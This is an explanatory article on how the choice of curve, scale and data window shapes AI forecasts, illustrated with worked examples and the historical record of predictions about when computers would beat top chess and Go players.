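# Linear and exponential extrapolation in AI forecasting, and the record of predictions about games

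## How the assumed curve changes a forecast

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to estimate when a computer will first do something it cannot do today. They have applied it to chess, the board game Go, video games and, more recently, exam-style tests and programming work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes it as widely considered the most common statistical technique in forecasting. The usual alternative is judgement, often gathered by surveying experts. Much of the evidence on how well either approach works comes from games, because strong players have had numerical ratings for decades and public matches show whether a computer can beat them.

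Anyone who extrapolates makes four choices. The measure is the quantity on the vertical axis. The fitting window is the span of past data that the curve has to match. The functional form is the kind of curve, such as a straight line, an exponential or a curve that levels off. The threshold is the value that stands for the ability being forecast, and the crossing date is when the extended curve reaches it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a chart in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook. Its measure was the rating of the best chess program, its fitting window began in 1965, and its threshold was the strength of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Many other AI forecasts did not make these choices because they were about machine intelligence in general, for which nobody had a measure.

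### Four curves through two points

Suppose a program scores 100 on a test at the start of 2014 and 200 at the start of 2016, and the best human scores 800. Let y be the program's score, t the number of years since the start of 2014, y₀ the program's score at that time, and Y the threshold.

A straight line adds the same amount a every year, here 50 points. The score has to rise 700 points to match the human's, which takes 700/50 = 14 years, so the crossing date is 2028. An exponential multiplies the score by the same factor every year. Here the doubling time d is two years, and going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings, or six years, so the program matches the human in 2020.

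The logistic curve, or S-curve, starts like an exponential and slows towards a ceiling L. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write its yearly growth as k·y·(1 − y/L), where y is the score. While the score is small next to the ceiling, the bracket is close to 1 and the score grows exponentially at rate k. As the score approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards 0, and so does growth. If the ceiling in the example is 500, the two scores fix k at about 0.49 a year, and the curve passes through 320 in 2018. It never reaches 800, but it does reach thresholds below the ceiling, sometimes at close to the same date as the straight line. It reaches 450 in the spring of 2021, a few months after the straight line.

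A hyperbola is the best-known case of superexponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks. In the example, the score takes two years to double from 100 to 200, one year to reach 400, six months to reach 800, and three months to double again. The intervals, continued indefinitely, add up to four years, so the curve goes to infinity at the start of 2018. This happens because the percentage growth rate is proportional to the level already reached, as if every gain made the next one come faster. No test score can be infinite, so a forecaster who fits a hyperbola has to say what growth pattern replaces it before that date.

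| Curve | Score after t years | Years until the score reaches Y | Score in 2018 | Reaches 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y₀ + a·t | (Y − y₀)/a | 300 | 2028 |
| Exponential | y₀·2^(t/d) | d·log₂(Y/y₀) | 400 | 2020 |
| Logistic, ceiling L = 500 | L/(1 + A·e^(−kt)), with A = (L − y₀)/y₀ | (1/k)·ln(A·Y/(L − Y)), only if Y is below L | 320 | never |
| Hyperbola | C/(T − t), here C = 400 and T = 4 | T − C/Y | infinite | mid-2017 |

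All four curves pass exactly through both scores, so the whole spread, from mid-2017 to never, comes from the choice of curve.

### Why early data do not settle the matter

A third measurement hardly helps the forecaster choose between the curves if the test is slightly noisy. At the start of 2015, the straight line is at 150, the logistic at 145, the exponential at 141 and the hyperbola at 133. If the same program can score ten points higher or lower on another day, a reading of 143 is consistent with all four.

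Choosing the logistic in advance does not settle the forecast, because the ceiling still has to be estimated. Three readings are just enough to calculate it. With 100 in 2014 and 200 in 2016, a reading of 145 in 2015 gives a ceiling of about 500, and a reading of 147 gives 375. A reading of 143 gives about 920, which is high enough for the curve to cross 800, in the second half of 2023. At a little over 141 there is no ceiling, and the curve is the plain exponential. A reading of 150 lies exactly on the straight line, but it also fits a logistic curve with a ceiling of 300.

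Sandberg and colleagues explain that early data carry much information about the growth rate k but almost none about the ceiling, because the term that contains the ceiling has barely begun to affect growth. After the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, new data carry much information about the ceiling and little about k. Their hardest case is a curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to bend. No amount of data from before the bend, even perfect data, could distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5.

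They also tested the estimate on simulated data from a curve with a ceiling of 1, taking five readings from before the inflection point and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. The set-up favoured the method, because they had assumed beforehand that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and the middle of that range is the right answer. They say that a single trial, which is all a real forecaster gets, would be far less certain.

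Fitted S-curves also tend to underestimate growth, putting the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, likewise reports that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Oil is the standard example. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have since announced one imminent peak after another, but Sandberg and colleagues found production still increasing when they wrote. Both works recommend taking the highest ceiling that the data allow, and Sandberg and colleagues would generally treat even an estimate made before the inflection point as a lower bound. This advice does not apply when the ceiling is known on other grounds, such as the maximum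 score of 100% in an exam.

An exponential that has only just begun to grow is also close to a straight line, as *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) notes for population growth. The curves become easier to tell apart the more times the quantity has doubled within the window. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tracked the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, which rose from two seconds to 110 minutes in about six years, more than eleven doublings. An exponential fitted those data very well, while a straight line and a hyperbola both fitted poorly. They still could not exclude a logistic curve, and considered it essentially impossible to predict when or whether a plateau would come.

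### The scale decides what counts as linear

An exponential curve becomes a straight line if the forecaster plots the logarithm of the score. In the example, a straight line through the two points gives 2028 on an ordinary scale and 2020 on a logarithmic one. Forecasters could call either result a linear extrapolation, so the term is meaningful only if they state the scale. The same is true of claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

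Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, puts this strongly: progress that is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other. Her illustration is a chess program on ever faster hardware. The number of positions that it examines grows exponentially, the depth to which it searches grows logarithmically with speed, and its Elo rating grows linearly. (The last of these is only rough. In experiments of the 1970s that she cites, an extra level of search was worth about 200 rating points to a middling program and less to a strong one.)

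Elo ratings come up constantly in this subject. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised them so that a given gap in points would always mean the same expected result. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Dividing the expected score by what is left over for the opponent gives the odds, and these simplify to 10^(D/400). Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, and about 120 points double them.

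Grace reports that chess programs gained roughly 50 Elo points a year over four decades. That is linear growth in rating but exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent, which double about every 2.4 years. The expected score follows an S-curve. A program that starts 400 points behind the champion scores 9% against him at first, 50% after eight years and 91% after sixteen. Someone who followed only the match results would see years of defeats and then a rather sudden takeover, even though the rating rose steadily. Ratings alone may not be enough to forecast when programs will overtake humans, because Elo compares players within a pool, and a list compiled from programs playing each other does not show where humans stand until some of the programs play humans.

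Amateur Go players climb through the kyu grades and then the dan grades. A difference of one grade corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player has on the board at the start, so the number of stones that makes a game even measures the gap in strength. Professional dan grades are a separate scale with much smaller steps, so grade numbers alone do not show how much a program must improve to go from strong amateur to top professional. Grace puts the progress of Go programs at about one stone a year over three decades. This progress is linear in stones, but it is linear in Elo only if a stone is worth the same number of Elo points at every level of play.

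For video games such as those on the Atari console, researchers usually report human-normalised scores. They subtract random play's score from the system's score, divide by the gap between random play and a professional human tester, and express the result as a percentage. Random play therefore scores 0% and the tester 100%, and a system can score several thousand percent.

Shifting the zero point in this way doesn't affect a straight-line forecast, but it changes an exponential one. If random play scores 50 on the invented test, the program's lead over random play was 50 in 2014 and 150 in 2016. The lead tripled while the raw score doubled, so an exponential fitted to the lead reaches human level towards the end of 2018, more than a year sooner than before. Exponential extrapolation needs a scale with a meaningful zero. The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, which is one reason not to speak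 of an Elo rating doubling.

### From a level to a date

AI forecasts usually give a date, and an extrapolated date is more sensitive to small errors in the data than it looks. Suppose that the score of 200 in 2016 was lucky and the program's true level was 180. The straight line then rises by 40 points a year instead of the assumed 50, and the forecast for 2018 should have been 260 instead of 300. The same error in the slope shifts the date more when the threshold is further away. The date for reaching 300 moves only from 2018 to 2019, but the date for reaching 800 moves from 2028 to the middle of 2031.

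An error in the level causes an even larger error in the date where the curve is nearly flat, because the error in the date is the error in the level divided by the slope. The logistic curve in the example, which has an assumed ceiling of 500, reaches 490 late in 2024. If the ceiling is actually 490, an error of 2%, the curve never reaches 490.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how such errors build up for the costs of technologies, many of which fall exponentially. They take the logarithm of the cost, so that the trend is a straight line, and assume that every year brings a random shock whose effect persists. The forecast error after τ years then has two parts:

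error = τ × (true slope − estimated slope) + the sum of the shocks in those τ years.

If the forecaster estimates the slope from the last m yearly changes, the average squared error, in units of the variance of one year's shock, comes to

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The term τ represents the accumulated shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the slope exactly. The term τ²/m comes from error in estimating the slope, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast horizon is longer than the window. A typical error ten years out is nearly eight times the size of one year's shock if the window contains five yearly changes, and about four times if it contains twenty.

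Farmer and Lafond tested the approach by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and comparing the result with what followed. They made several thousand such forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. After they allowed for some correlation between shocks in neighbouring years, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the theory implied, which is decent evidence that exponential trends in cost can last for decades. There is a selection effect, though, because they started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster partway through that period could not have used the full record to exclude them.

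The formula favours long windows, but it assumes that the slope has stayed the same. If the slope changed recently, the older data are misleading, and a short window responds faster but gives a noisier estimate. The choice of window can move a forecast date by years. Kwa and colleagues put the crossing date for month-long software tasks in mid-2029 using all their data from 2019 on, and largely in 2027 or late 2026 using only data from 2024 and 2025.

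When uncertainty is this large, a forecast that gives only a date is hard to judge right or wrong, because a forecaster who says 2028 may have thought 2027 almost as likely or ruled it out. Probabilities are easier to check. They are usually measured with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over a set of forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and perfect forecasts score 0. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25 and requires no knowledge of the subject.

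## Chess forecasts, 1957 to 1997

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI researcher, made the best-known early forecast about computer chess in 1957, when he had nothing to extrapolate. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his prediction that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless "the rules bar it from competition". In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email to a computer scientist who wanted the reference, Simon recalled that he and his collaborator Allen Newell had made the prediction at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America and published it in 1958.

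Simon based his forecast on what computers had recently done and how fast research was moving. He said that one computer played a fair game of checkers and several others knew the rudiments of chess, but he had no measure of playing strength. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built the chess computer Deep Thought, say in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that programmers could not get a machine to observe the rules of chess until 1958. When the ten years ran out, the leading program was MacHack-6, which Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It had reached the standard of an average tournament player, about 1500 rating points, in 1966. The world champion was rated more than 1,000 points higher. *ComputerChess History* (1990) attributes the forecast's failure to a gross underestimate of how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model.

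### Levy's bets

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, £500 that no program would beat him within ten years. The stake was more than half Levy's annual salary. Levy recounts the bet in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). He had just beaten McCarthy in a casual game at a party in Edinburgh, and McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, took half of McCarthy's side. Others joined over the next few years, and Michie raised his share, which brought the total to £1,250. One of them, Seymour Papert, was so confident that he first offered to bet that a program would beat Levy within five years.

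Neither Levy nor McCarthy had a trend to extrapolate. Levy had easily beaten an early-1960s program a few weeks before their bet, and McCarthy had faith in his field. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy later wrote that until 1977 no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile. In 1978 he played Chess 4.7, a Northwestern University program that ran on a mainframe, and won by 3½ to 1½. That score corresponds to a gap of about 150 Elo points, but Levy thought the true gap was at least 200 because he had lost his one game by deliberately choosing a risky tactical opening.

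Levy then bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no program would beat him for another five years. He won that bet too, in 1984, by beating Cray Blitz, the reigning computer champion. After that he stopped betting, because he could see the programs catching up, and offered a prize to the first team whose program beat him. Deep Thought did so at the end of 1989, by four games to nil, a result Levy had predicted. It had taken twenty-one years, rather than the ten McCarthy had forecast.

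Levy was much less successful when he looked further ahead. In the early 1970s, he predicted that no program would play as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before 2000, and called an electronic world champion science fiction. He recalled this forecast in an interview with the magazine *Omni*, reproduced in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. By the summer of 1990, Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 games against International Masters.

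### Dates for beating the champion

Around 1980 someone asked the participants in a World Computer Chess Championship when a computer would beat the human champion. Ken Thompson, co-inventor of the Unix operating system and programmer of the chess machine Belle, described the answers at a conference in 2012. As he remembered it, everyone else was extremely optimistic, while he said 2011, which was 14 years too late. He was recalling this three decades later, and his account does not give the other participants' dates. Any answer from 1984 to 2010 would have been closer than his, so the optimists may well have done better.

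Levy made his best forecast in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986), published the year after Garry Kasparov became world champion. Thirty years later, in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, Levy wrote that the article had named 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning champion, and a program did so that year. But *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Whitley, 1993), a post to an internet chess group, describes the forecast differently. Summarising a 1991 book by Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn, Whitley wrote that Levy had extrapolated the ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985, and that the graph reached world champion level in 1994.

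These accounts do not show how Levy arrived at 1997. He may have read 1994 off the graph as the year of equal ratings and allowed three more years for an actual match win, but neither account includes this. The extrapolation is documented only secondhand and only for 1994, and the evidence for the 1997 date is his own later statement.

More forecasts followed as programs began to beat grandmasters. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. Keene (1989), in *Computer slayer*, reported that Hans Berliner, whose team built the program Hitech, expected computers to outplay the champion within four years. At the 1989 computer championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players gave estimates, which Whitley took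 from the same 1991 book. The table shows these alongside two later forecasts.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Basis | Date given | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | 1986 | Ratings of programs, 1967–1985 | 1994 (or 1997, by his own account) | 3 years early (or none) |
| Berliner | by 1989 | Not stated | by 1993 | 4 years early |
| Edmonton poll, median | 1989 | Judgement | about 2000 | 3 years late |
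| Edmonton poll, mean | 1989 | Judgement | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy, in the Edmonton poll | 1989 | Judgement | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Deep Thought team | 1990 | Speed of search | 1992 at the earliest | 5 years early |
| Robert Hyatt, author of Cray Blitz | 1993 | Weak judgement of positions | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

The mean excludes answers of "never", which at least one person gave. In Edmonton, Hyatt had predicted 2000, but he moved to a later date after years of trying to teach his program when an isolated passed pawn is an asset and when it is a liability. More oddly, Levy had drawn a graph that showed programs reaching the champion's level in 1994, and three years later he predicted it would happen twenty years after that date.

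### How speed became rating points

A chess program looks ahead by generating its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on. A ply is one move by one side. Hsu and colleagues give about 38 moves for a typical position, so each extra ply would multiply the number of positions to examine by about 38. A technique called alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, reduces this factor to about six, so a program needs about six times the speed to look one ply deeper in the same time.

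A sixfold increase in speed is nearly 2.6 doublings, so at 200 rating points per ply, the gain that programmers found in the 1970s, each doubling is worth about 77 points. As long as that holds and speed keeps doubling at a constant rate, the rating rises in a straight line:

rating after t years = rating today + g × t/d,

where g is the gain per doubling and d is the number of years that speed takes to double. With g at 77 and d at two years, faster hardware alone adds about 39 points a year. This method is called brute force, because it needs little knowledge of chess. McCarthy wrote to Levy, when he paid his share of the bet, that he had expected to win through an intelligent program and was sorry that the real progress had come from brute force.

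But the gain shrank as programs got stronger. Thompson matched versions of Belle that differed only in speed, and found that each extra ply added the full 200 points only between ratings of 1400 and 2000. For programs in 2008, Grace estimates that doubling processor speed added between 0 and 30 points on one rating list, though players on chess forums commonly assumed 60.

Some programmers had expected this, in effect forecasting an S-curve. Gillogly (1981), in *Limitations of brute-force programs*, reported that an extra half-hour of thinking time per fifty moves still added 80 points to his own weak program's rating, but presumed that the gain would start to level off a few rating classes higher. A month earlier, mclure (1981), in *John McCarthy and computer chess*, had reported Thompson's view that brute force might already have hit a "brick wall".

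They were right that search would bring smaller gains, but ratings kept rising. Grace cites an estimate of about 40 points a year from 1960 to 1994, and a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association shows about 50 a year from 1985 to 2007. Her evidence on the causes is noisy but consistent with hardware supplying about half of the gain and better software the rest. On identical hardware, for example, version 4.1 of the program Rybka was about 200 points stronger than version 1.1. The linear rise in ratings combined hardware and software gains, and no law of computer hardware guaranteed it.

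The Deep Thought team forecast the rating of the machine's successor from speed alone. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and had a performance rating of about 2600. Its successor was to examine a billion, about 1,300 times as many. Each extra ply of search took six times the speed, so the successor could search four plies deeper. If the observed relation between speed and strength held, those plies would add 200 points each and bring the rating to 3400, by the team's account 500 points above Kasparov's record. The team thought that with other improvements the machine might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

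Three of the four team members went to IBM to build its successor, Deep Blue. It lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. By then it examined about 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned speed. The team's rule predicts a rating of about 3200 at that speed. If Deep Blue was roughly Kasparov's equal, about 2900 on the scale the team used, the prediction was about 300 points too high.

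Even the 300 points the machine did gain did not all come from speed. Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *the implications of deep blue vs kasparov*, note that its speed only doubled between the two matches, which adds a fraction of a ply to its search. Grandmasters nevertheless saw a qualitative change in its play. Simon and Seirawan credit most of the improvement to added chess knowledge.

### A line through the ratings of 1986

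Extrapolating the ratings themselves avoids this problem, because the ratings already include the effect of better software. Hsu and colleagues' history supplies three figures that a forecaster could have used in 1986: about 1500 in 1966, 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983. The line that fits them best by least squares is

rating = 1900 + 40.5 × (year − 1976).

Kasparov's rating was then 2740, according to The Spectator (1986). The line reaches 2740 in the autumn of 1996, eight months before he lost to Deep Blue.

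The extrapolation looks more accurate than the data justify, because it mixes two rating scales. The levels of 2000 and 2200 are US Chess Federation ratings, whereas Kasparov's 2740 is an international rating. Levy put ratings on the American scale about 150 points higher, which would give Kasparov about 2890, close to the 2900 implied by the Deep Thought team. The line does not reach that level until 2000.

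The choice of years to fit matters nearly as much. A line through only the last two figures rises by 50 points a year, and so does one that adds an earlier figure of 800 for 1956. That earlier figure comes from a chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), so a forecaster in 1986 would have had to estimate it independently.

| Ratings used | Points gained per year | Reaches 2740 | Reaches 2890 |
|---|---|---|---|
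| 1966, 1979, 1983 | 40.5 | 1996 | 2000 |
| 1979, 1983 | 50 | 1993 | 1996 |
| 1956, 1966, 1979, 1983 | 50 | 1993 | 1996 |

The dates range from 1993 to 2000, which is still a useful forecast ten years ahead. Levy's date of 1994 is within that range, and a forecaster could easily have reached it by comparing the two scales without converting them. The straight line was also reasonably accurate before then. It reaches 2400 in the spring of 1988, and Hitech passed that rating around the end of the decade, early enough for one chess programmer to win a $50 bet he had made in 1985. In 1990 Deep Thought's official rating of 2552 was somewhat above the line.

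### Whether the trend beat the experts

Extrapolating from ratings worked on some dates, but the two most famous failed forecasts are poor evidence for it. In 1957 there was no series of ratings, and in 1968 there was little more than MacHack's first result. For a program to match Levy by 1978, as McCarthy predicted, ratings would have had to rise from 1500 to about 2510 on the American scale in twelve years, or 84 points a year. They rose at less than half that rate, but McCarthy could not have looked this up when he made his forecast.

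A rough trend existed by the time of the poll around 1980. A line through ratings of 1500 in 1966 and 2000 in 1979 climbs about 38 points a year. It reaches 2725, the peak rating in that period of the reigning champion, Anatoly Karpov, in late 1997, or in 2001 after conversion to the American scale. Either date is far more accurate than Thompson's 2011, though two data points are too few to support any forecast well.

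By 1989 opinion and extrapolation were about equally accurate. The median answer in the Edmonton poll missed by three years, as did Levy's graph, and was closer than the Deep Thought team's extrapolation from speed. Many of the 43 respondents must have known how ratings had been rising, so the poll was hardly independent of the trend. The large errors came from individuals, such as Levy and Hyatt, who predicted a date well after the one the trend implied. Levy's forecasts are the clearest evidence in favour of the trend, since his extrapolation was 14 years closer than his later opinion.

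An error of two or three years in these forecasts means little, because a six-game match between near-equals can go either way and can take place only if the champion agrees to play. One contributor to the 1993 discussion predicted that a match would never take place, arguing that no champion would accept once machines were obviously improving. Levy (1997), reviewing the predictions after Deep Blue's win, concluded only that the machine was among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

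The date also depended on money and specialised engineering. The team built Deep Thought's forerunner from parts worth at most $1,000 and began Deep Thought with about $5,000. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, had chips designed for chess and the backing of IBM. It still fit the trend, because the earlier record came from exceptional machines too. Northwestern's program had run on successive generations of large computers, and IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become* describes the special hardware that Joe Condon designed for Belle. Anyone extending the trend had to assume that somebody would keep paying for such machines.

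Programs for personal computers were several years behind. Contributors to the 1993 discussion put the ratings of good ones at roughly 2400 to 2460. If those ratings are comparable with the American scale, these programs would have reached Kasparov's 2890 in about 2002 by gaining 50 points a year.

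## Go forecasts by judgement, 1965 to 2014

By the turn of the century, programs played backgammon, checkers, chess, Othello and Scrabble at world-class level, as Schaeffer (2001) noted in a survey of game-playing programs. They were still poor at Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to enclose more territory than the other and to capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Most people who forecast when a program would beat the best Go players judged how hard the game was instead of fitting a trend, and some were wrong by decades.

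### Why the chess method failed in Go

Chess programs became strong by searching many moves ahead and scoring the positions they reached. Go has far more moves to search. The first player can choose any of 361 points, while White in chess has 20 opening moves. *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997) put the average over a whole game at about 200 possible moves per turn in Go and 35 in chess. It estimated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would take a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go, even after pruning.

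Faster computers would eventually have solved that problem. With alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the search time by roughly the square root of the number of available moves, which is about six in chess and 14 in Go. Computer speed has to double 2.6 times to add a ply in chess and 3.8 times in Go, so on the same hardware trend the search would deepen about two-thirds as fast in Go as in chess. Cutting the search time from a year and a half to three minutes takes 18 doublings. At one doubling every two years, Go programs would have been searching 14 moves ahead by about 2033.

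A deep search helps only if the program can tell which of the final positions are good. A chess program can count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and then adjust for where the pieces stand. Go stones are all identical, and their value depends on whether the opponent can capture them. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue, estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a program might have to search between 1,000 and a million positions to determine whether a single group of stones can be captured. A typical game has more than ten such groups on the board at once, and the capture or survival of one can affect whether its neighbours survive.

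Strong players make these judgements by eye, so programmers tried to write down what the players knew. David Fotland's program The Many Faces of Go recognised about 1,100 patterns and used them and about 200 strategic ideas to narrow the 200 possible moves to five or ten. Fotland told The New York Times that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

Programs of this kind gained little from faster hardware. According to computer-go.info, a website about computer Go, processor speeds were still doubling every two years in 2006, but the methods in the best Go programs scaled badly or not at all. The yearly challenge matches of Taiwan's Ing Foundation give some idea of how well the programs played. In 1998, 1999 and 2000, the foundation matched a leading program against three trainee professionals of about amateur 6-dan strength. The program lost all three games each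 year, even with nine handicap stones.

Go forecasters therefore had no equivalent of the chess rule that each doubling of computer speed adds a certain number of rating points to a program. That changed after 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a position is by playing it out many times with partly random moves. Programs that used it got stronger on faster machines.

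### Forecasts from 1965 to 2007

The statistician I. J. Good thought it would be "even more difficult" to program a computer to play a reasonable game of Go than of chess, but he gave no date (*The Mystery of Go*, 1965). He was right about the order. When the first Go program that could beat an absolute beginner appeared in 1968, MacHack already played chess like an average tournament player. Good saw two ways to make progress on Go. Programmers could express the principles of good play in precise quantities, or they could design a program that learned. They spent most of the next forty years on the first approach.

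The longest forecast came two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a Go fan, told The New York Times, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and added that it might take even longer. His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice.

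That describes how weak the programs were in 1997, but a forecast also needs a rate of improvement, which Hut did not mention. Some evidence was available, since one program had needed 17 handicap stones to win the Ing Foundation's challenge in 1991 and another had won with 13 in 1995. The article treated a win over a Go champion as a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the human kind. Anyone who believed that had a reason to put the date very far off, though many people had believed much the same about chess until May 1997.

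Other people were less pessimistic that summer. Finney (1997), in *Re*, a message to an online discussion, reported that players of a betting game called the Foresight Exchange put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, better than a forecast of 50% would have. It also implies that the players' median date was earlier than 2020. It is the only forecast in this section from before 2006 that combined several people's opinions into a checkable number.

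David Levy, who had won his bets on chess, recalled in HuffPost UK in 2016 two forecasts he had made about Go. He had said that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, which was correct but a safe forecast, given how badly programs played. Since then he had been saying that world champion level would take until "2035 or thereabouts".

Levy's reason was that strong players could not explain their judgements to programmers. They might say that one side had "better shape", but nobody could turn that into a number, and he did not see how programs could improve quickly unless someone did. His reasoning assumed that a program had to get its judgement from what experts could put into words. Monte Carlo programs needed much less of that knowledge, and AlphaGo, the program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that eventually beat the best players, learned from moves in recorded games.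 Levy kept his forecast of 2035 for years after the first Monte Carlo programs appeared. He blamed his error instead on not having allowed for DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, deciding to work on Go.

Hsu was the only one of these forecasters who thought the chess method would work for Go. He argued in detail in IEEE Spectrum that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years".

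To handle the large number of possible moves in Go, Hsu proposed combining alpha-beta with a second pruning technique. Searching one ply deeper would then multiply the work by about the fourth root of the number of moves. For 200 moves that is less than four, compared with a factor of six in chess programs. To judge positions, a program could store the result of each local life-and-death search and reuse it until a player moved nearby. Hsu expected a single modern chip to run 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. He expected a machine with 480 such chips to be another 100 times as fast, and ten more years of progress in chip-making to add a further factor of 100, for a total of a million times Deep Blue's speed.

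Hsu extrapolated only the hardware part of this forecast. To get from speed to playing strength, he assumed that the best Go players calculate about as deeply as the best chess players, and he called his estimate of the speed a machine would really need a "gut feeling". He also had a stake in the answer, since he was organising a project at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing to test these ideas.

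He was right about the date, because AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. But he had expected Monte Carlo techniques to play no significant role in a machine that could beat the best humans, and AlphaGo combined them with neural networks. He deserves credit for taking seriously what a well-funded team could build, but his forecast is weak evidence that brute force is a sound basis for predicting when Go programs will improve.

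### The Cook and Tromp bet

One forecast from 1997 was backed by a bet with clear terms, though it set a much lower threshold. Darren Cook, a software developer who had been researching computer Go since 1993, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1-dan, the lowest amateur dan grade, and, according to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), when programs would beat world champions. John Tromp, a researcher and amateur player, found the answers optimistic. He offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

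The people who answered Cook could not easily have agreed even on how strong programs were at the time. According to computer-go.info, the best were about 1-kyu, one grade below 1-dan. But the site's list of matches between humans and programs shows that in November 1997 HandTalk, a leading program, needed an 11-stone handicap to win two games out of three against trainees of about 6-dan, which would make it roughly 5-kyu. The following year Jean-loup Gailly, himself a 5-kyu player, gave HandTalk 17 stones and still won, which would put it at 22-kyu or worse. Gailly had learned to exploit its weaknesses over many games, and he played the commercial version, which may have been weaker. Even so, the estimates differ by about twenty grades.

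Tromp had improved from 1-kyu to 2-dan between the bet and the match, so the program had to be about two grades stronger to beat him. Cook used The Many Faces of Go, which was not the best program available. Zen had reached 3-dan on the KGS internet Go server in 2009, but its author declined to enter it. In a forum poll that closed the day before the match, 22 of 36 voters picked Tromp to win and seven picked the computer (shapenaji, 2010, *The Shodan Go Bet*). Tromp won 4–0 in London in December 2010.

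In January 2012 Tromp played a rerun against Zen and lost by three games to one. Zen ran on a single computer with two six-core processors rather than a supercomputer. Tromp's forecast, made more than thirteen years ahead, had been correct by only about a year. The result might have been different if Zen had played in 2010. According to the website's page on the match, Zen's rating suggested that it should beat him, though Tromp could have trained against it and learned its habits.

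### The show of hands in June 2012

Five months after the rerun, the Association for Computing Machinery held a conference for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. During a panel discussion, somebody asked Ken Thompson when computers would beat humans at Go. The moderator put the question to the audience, starting at 90 years and working down in steps of ten. One man chose "less than 10 years", and people laughed. He cited progress in areas such as the analysis of facial expressions and said that Go would "be solved in less than 10 years". AlphaGo beat a professional a little over three years later.

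The vote was too ambiguous to support the story people have since told, that only one person in a room full of eminent computer scientists was right. When the moderator said "90 years", he seems to have meant within 90 years, but some of the audience apparently took him to mean about 90 years from now. A fair number of people raised their hands at ten years, and if they meant "within ten years", they were right too. Many others never raised a hand, either because they thought computers would need more than a century or because they did not want to make a public prediction.

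The order of the answers probably mattered, since an audience that hears 90 years first may settle on a later date than one that hears five first. Thompson had also just warned against optimism by recalling the chess forecasts of around 1980, though his own had been far too late. It was also unclear what a computer had to do to count as beating humans, because programs could already beat strong amateurs by then.

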